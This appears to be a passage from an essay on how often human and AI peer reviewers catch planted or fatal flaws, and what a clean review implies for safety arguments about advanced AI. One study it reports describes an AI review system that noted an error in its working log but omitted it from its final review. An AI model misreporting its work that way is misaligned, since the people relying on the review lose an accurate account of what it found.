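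That figure would be misleading as a catch rate for a fatal flaw, because the reviewers had nine chances to find a reason for rejection. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an argument has a single fatal flaw, the reviewer gets only one chance. The 29% may be a little too low, however, since some reviewers may have stopped looking after finding enough to reject the paper.

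Reviewers also caught some errors much more often than others, which the average doesn't show. They most often noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

The catch rate can even depend on the paper's conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers assessed a paper that reported either a positive result or no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, though the two were otherwise the same. If people look less hard for mistakes when they like the result, a reviewer who hopes a new AI system is safe may miss flaws in an argument for its safety that she would find in an argument that it is dangerous.

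### AI reviewers find more

Early language models did fairly well on a small test. The 2025 survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* cites an experiment by Liu and Shah in which models found the planted error in seven of 13 computer science papers. Newer tests are larger and use stronger models.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, and the best system found 71.6% of the errors. That system caught about 85% of mistakes in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

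In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested twelve systems. The best system in astrophysics caught 70.6% of the errors, and a different system caught 81.1% in machine learning. With the same model and tools, detailed instructions raised one system's catch rate in astrophysics from 29% to 61%. So when a company says an AI reviewer checked its argument, readers learn little unless the company also says how it ran the review.

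Results were much worse in *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a test on 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, and three rivals caught 15–21%. The best system sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. It was built on a small model, which may partly explain the worse results. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the best rates today are probably higher.

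The table shows what a 30% chance of a fatal flaw would become after a review that finds none, at some of these catch rates. It uses an assumed false-alarm rate of 10% throughout, because none of the studies measured the rate used in the formula.

| Reviewers | Planted errors found | Chance of a fatal flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ reviewers, first paper, Schroter and colleagues | 29% | 25% |
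| BMJ reviewers after home study, Schroter and colleagues | 35% | 24% |
| Best system, one error per paper, *ProReviewer* | 27% | 26% |
| Best system, psychology, Litvak | 71% | 12% |
| Best system, eight fields, Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | 12% |
| Best system, astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% | 12% |
| Best system, machine learning, Zubeldia and colleagues | 81% | 8% |

The lower rows may be too favourable, because AI reviewers raise many objections. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were right. Zubeldia and colleagues checked objections to papers without planted errors, and for most systems fewer than 10% were clearly false. But *f* is the share of sound arguments that the reviewer condemns, which can be higher than the share of objections that are false. In machine learning, the best system made 69 objections to 15 papers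 without planted errors, and nine were false. If each of the nine was to a different paper, 60% of the papers received a false objection.

The false-alarm rate would be much lower if only objections that the reviewer called fatal counted, but these experiments didn't test how well reviewers judge which objections are fatal.

### Shared blind spots

Several AI reviewers find more errors together than any one of them does alone. Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors between them, and the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran within one review system found 83.3%. This is still far less than independent reviewers would have found. The two best models in Nguyen and colleagues' test caught 71.6% and 68.1%. If their misses had been independent, those two alone would have caught

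$$1-(1-0.716)(1-0.681)\approx0.91$$

and all six would have caught more than 99%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, since the researchers audited 40 of the planted errors and judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. The rest suggests that some errors are hard for every model.

Readers therefore need to know how many of the first reviewer's missed flaws a second reviewer would catch. In this test, the other five models together found about 41% of the errors the best model missed, although one of those five caught 68% of all the errors. When Litvak ran the same model on the same papers several times, the extra runs found nothing new, so a company that repeats a review with one model may gain almost nothing.

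Reviewers that work differently are a better choice. Zubeldia and colleagues found that two of the strongest systems in astrophysics caught the same false citations and numerical errors hardly more often than chance would predict. One always opened the cited papers, while the other wrote short programs to check the numbers. People and AI reviewers also tend to notice different things. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on the same papers, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new.

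### Why the rates may not carry over to AI risk

Outside reviewers of AI risk arguments have some advantages over the BMJ's reviewers. METR has spent weeks on some of its reviews and questioned staff at the company under review, whereas the BMJ's reviewers were unpaid, knew they were taking part in a study, and had only the paper. METR's catch rate could be well above 30% for these reasons alone.

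Other differences make a fatal flaw harder to find. A company's own staff usually check a risk argument and remove the easy mistakes before outsiders see it. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. A catch rate therefore depends on how hard the errors are to find as well as on the reviewer's skill, and nobody knows how hard the remaining errors in a risk argument are to find.

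The AI reviewers also did worst on deleted text. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one case, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged its absence. In a risk argument, the fatal flaw may be a danger that the company never considered or a result that it left out. Clinical trials have a standard form, so a medical reviewer can work through a checklist and notice a gap. Risk arguments for advanced AI are too new for anyone to have a complete checklist.

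Researchers could measure the catch rate directly by planting flaws in old risk arguments and sending them to the usual reviewers. Ten planted flaws would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 30% of flaws from one who catches 80%. The first would find six or more only about 5% of the time, and the second would find five or fewer about 3% of the time. The reviewers would have to agree to receive some doctored arguments without knowing which ones.

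### When an argument reports a tiny risk

A small chance of a flaw matters more when the argument concludes that the risk is very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *q* be the chance that the argument is flawed, *r* the risk if it is sound, and *s* the risk if it is flawed. Their formula for the full probability then amounts to

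$$P(\text{catastrophe})=(1-q)\,r+q\,s$$

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure so small that no human argument is reliable enough to justify it.

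Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is almost zero, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because practically any other figure is higher. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that this would cause a disaster. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

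The hardest number to supply is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is roughly the risk a reader would have estimated without the argument. Finding a flaw doesn't show that the danger is real. In one case Ord and colleagues describe, a particle collider in New York ran for five years on the basis of a safety report that cited the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed. They corrected the argument and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

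Ord and colleagues' formula also shows that the risk can remain far above a very low reported estimate even after a clean review. Suppose a developer reports a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from a new system. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument has a fatal flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall estimate of the risk is then about 0.3%. A clean review by someone who catches 30% of fatal flaws lowers it to about 0.25%, and one by someone who catches 80% lowers it to about 0.09%, which is still almost 90 times the reported figure. The reviewer would have to catch about 99.8% of fatal flaws to lower it to about twice the reported figure.

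For this reason, Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a low estimate with several independent arguments, as physicists did for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists first argued that any black hole would evaporate. They then argued that one stable enough to last would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stayed trapped in the Earth without harming it. Finally, they argued that the survival of certain dense stars rules out the kinds of black hole that could quickly consume the Earth. Each argument still offers some protection if the ones before it fail.

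They also recommend setting a red team of devil's advocates against the experts who estimate the risk, and say that such methods could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude. The planted-error studies suggest this is optimistic. If a reviewer catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, a clean review cuts the odds of a flaw by a factor of 4.5. Cutting them by a factor of a thousand would take clean reviews from five such reviewers whose errors are entirely independent.

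### What reviewers can learn from experience

Companies might hope that reviewers will get better with practice. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposite views of expert intuition, set out when that hope is reasonable. Kahneman was known for research on experts' errors, and Klein, who devised the pre-mortem, for research on their successes. They agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

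People can learn in an uncertain environment. Good poker players often lose a hand, but better choices win more often over time, and players see each result quickly. Larrick and Feiler similarly argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only if people get immediate, accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task.

A reviewer of risk arguments learns whether she is right when she points out, say, that a table doesn't add up. When she objects that six weeks of good behaviour are weak evidence about a model's goals, she may learn only whether the company and her colleagues were convinced. Practice may therefore make her more persuasive without making her more accurate.

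Reviewers learn more about the flaws they report than about the ones they miss, which they discover only if somebody else finds them. They can therefore easily overrate themselves. In the BMJ trial, just over 80% of the trained reviewers who answered the question expected their reviews to improve, but the improvement was slight and soon faded. Researchers could provide the missing feedback by planting flaws and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

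### Flaws anyone can check, and questions of weight

Some flaws are easy to verify once a reviewer has pointed them out. A company can recount its survey answers, test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or see that it never considered some route to harm. METR's May 2026 review found both a miscount and a neglected route to harm. Other objections are about how to weigh the evidence, for example how reassuring a set of tests is or how likely a model is to hide its goals. Two people can agree on every fact and step of such an argument and still disagree about its conclusion.

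Review should be much better at catching flaws that a reviewer can demonstrate, because only one competent reader has to notice them. If one reviewer in ten notices an invalid step, she can show it to the other nine, but if she thinks the tests deserve less weight, she can only give her reasons. The forecasters who argued about AI risk for weeks barely changed each other's minds that way. Omissions are the hardest of the demonstrable flaws to catch, because a reader can confirm one in a minute but may never think to look for it.

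In the BMJ trial, two researchers independently counted how many planted errors each review had found, and their counts agreed at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Two editors who rated the overall quality of the same reviews agreed less closely, at 0.65.

Studies measure reviewers' catch rates almost entirely on demonstrable flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions of interpretation because these generally have no known right answer to score against. A reviewer could therefore have an excellent catch rate in such a test and still give little reassurance about a real risk argument.

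Suppose again that the chance of a fatal flaw is 30%, split equally between demonstrable flaws and misjudged evidence. The reviewer catches 80% of the demonstrable flaws, but she objects to how the evidence was weighed in 10% of arguments, whether or not they are wrong. After she finds no fatal flaw, the chance of a demonstrable flaw falls from 15% to about 4%, while the chance that the company has misjudged the evidence rises from 15% to 17%. The total chance of a fatal flaw is then 21%. Applying her tested catch rate of 80% to both kinds of flaw would have put it at 9%.

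Experienced reviewers may reply that they judge weight well too, and that this is the main reason to hire them. They have seen many arguments fail and can often tell that a case is weak before they can say why. A study by Nguyen and colleagues gives this some support. They compared strong and weak papers from two AI conferences, and their best AI reviewer made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. If an AI reviewer can detect quality without being told to, an experienced person probably can too.

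However, Nguyen and colleagues identified the strong papers by their citations, awards and review scores, all of which depend on what other researchers thought of them. The result shows that a reviewer can predict expert opinion, which may itself be wrong. Experts also disagree about quality. *Reasons Reviewers Reject and Accept Manuscripts* cites research by Chubin and Hackett that put the reliability of reviewers' judgments at about 0.25. On the usual assumptions about measurement error, the correlation between one reviewer's ratings and true quality can't exceed the square root of that figure:

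$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$$

Averaging four reviewers' separate ratings would raise this limit to about 0.76. Reviewers may disagree partly because they focus on different aspects of a paper, so low agreement doesn't prove any of them is careless. But when agreement is low, one reviewer's general sense that a case is strong is a poor basis for confidence.

Some experienced reviewers of AI risk arguments may well have excellent judgment, but neither they nor their readers can tell which ones do. Reviewers could provide some evidence by giving probabilities for questions that will soon be settled, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test or whether an incident will come to light within six months. A reviewer who scored well on several dozen of these forecasts would be easier to trust on how much weight an argument deserves than a colleague with long experience and no record.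 But her record would mainly cover ordinary events, and she could still be badly wrong about a catastrophe unlike anything she had forecast.
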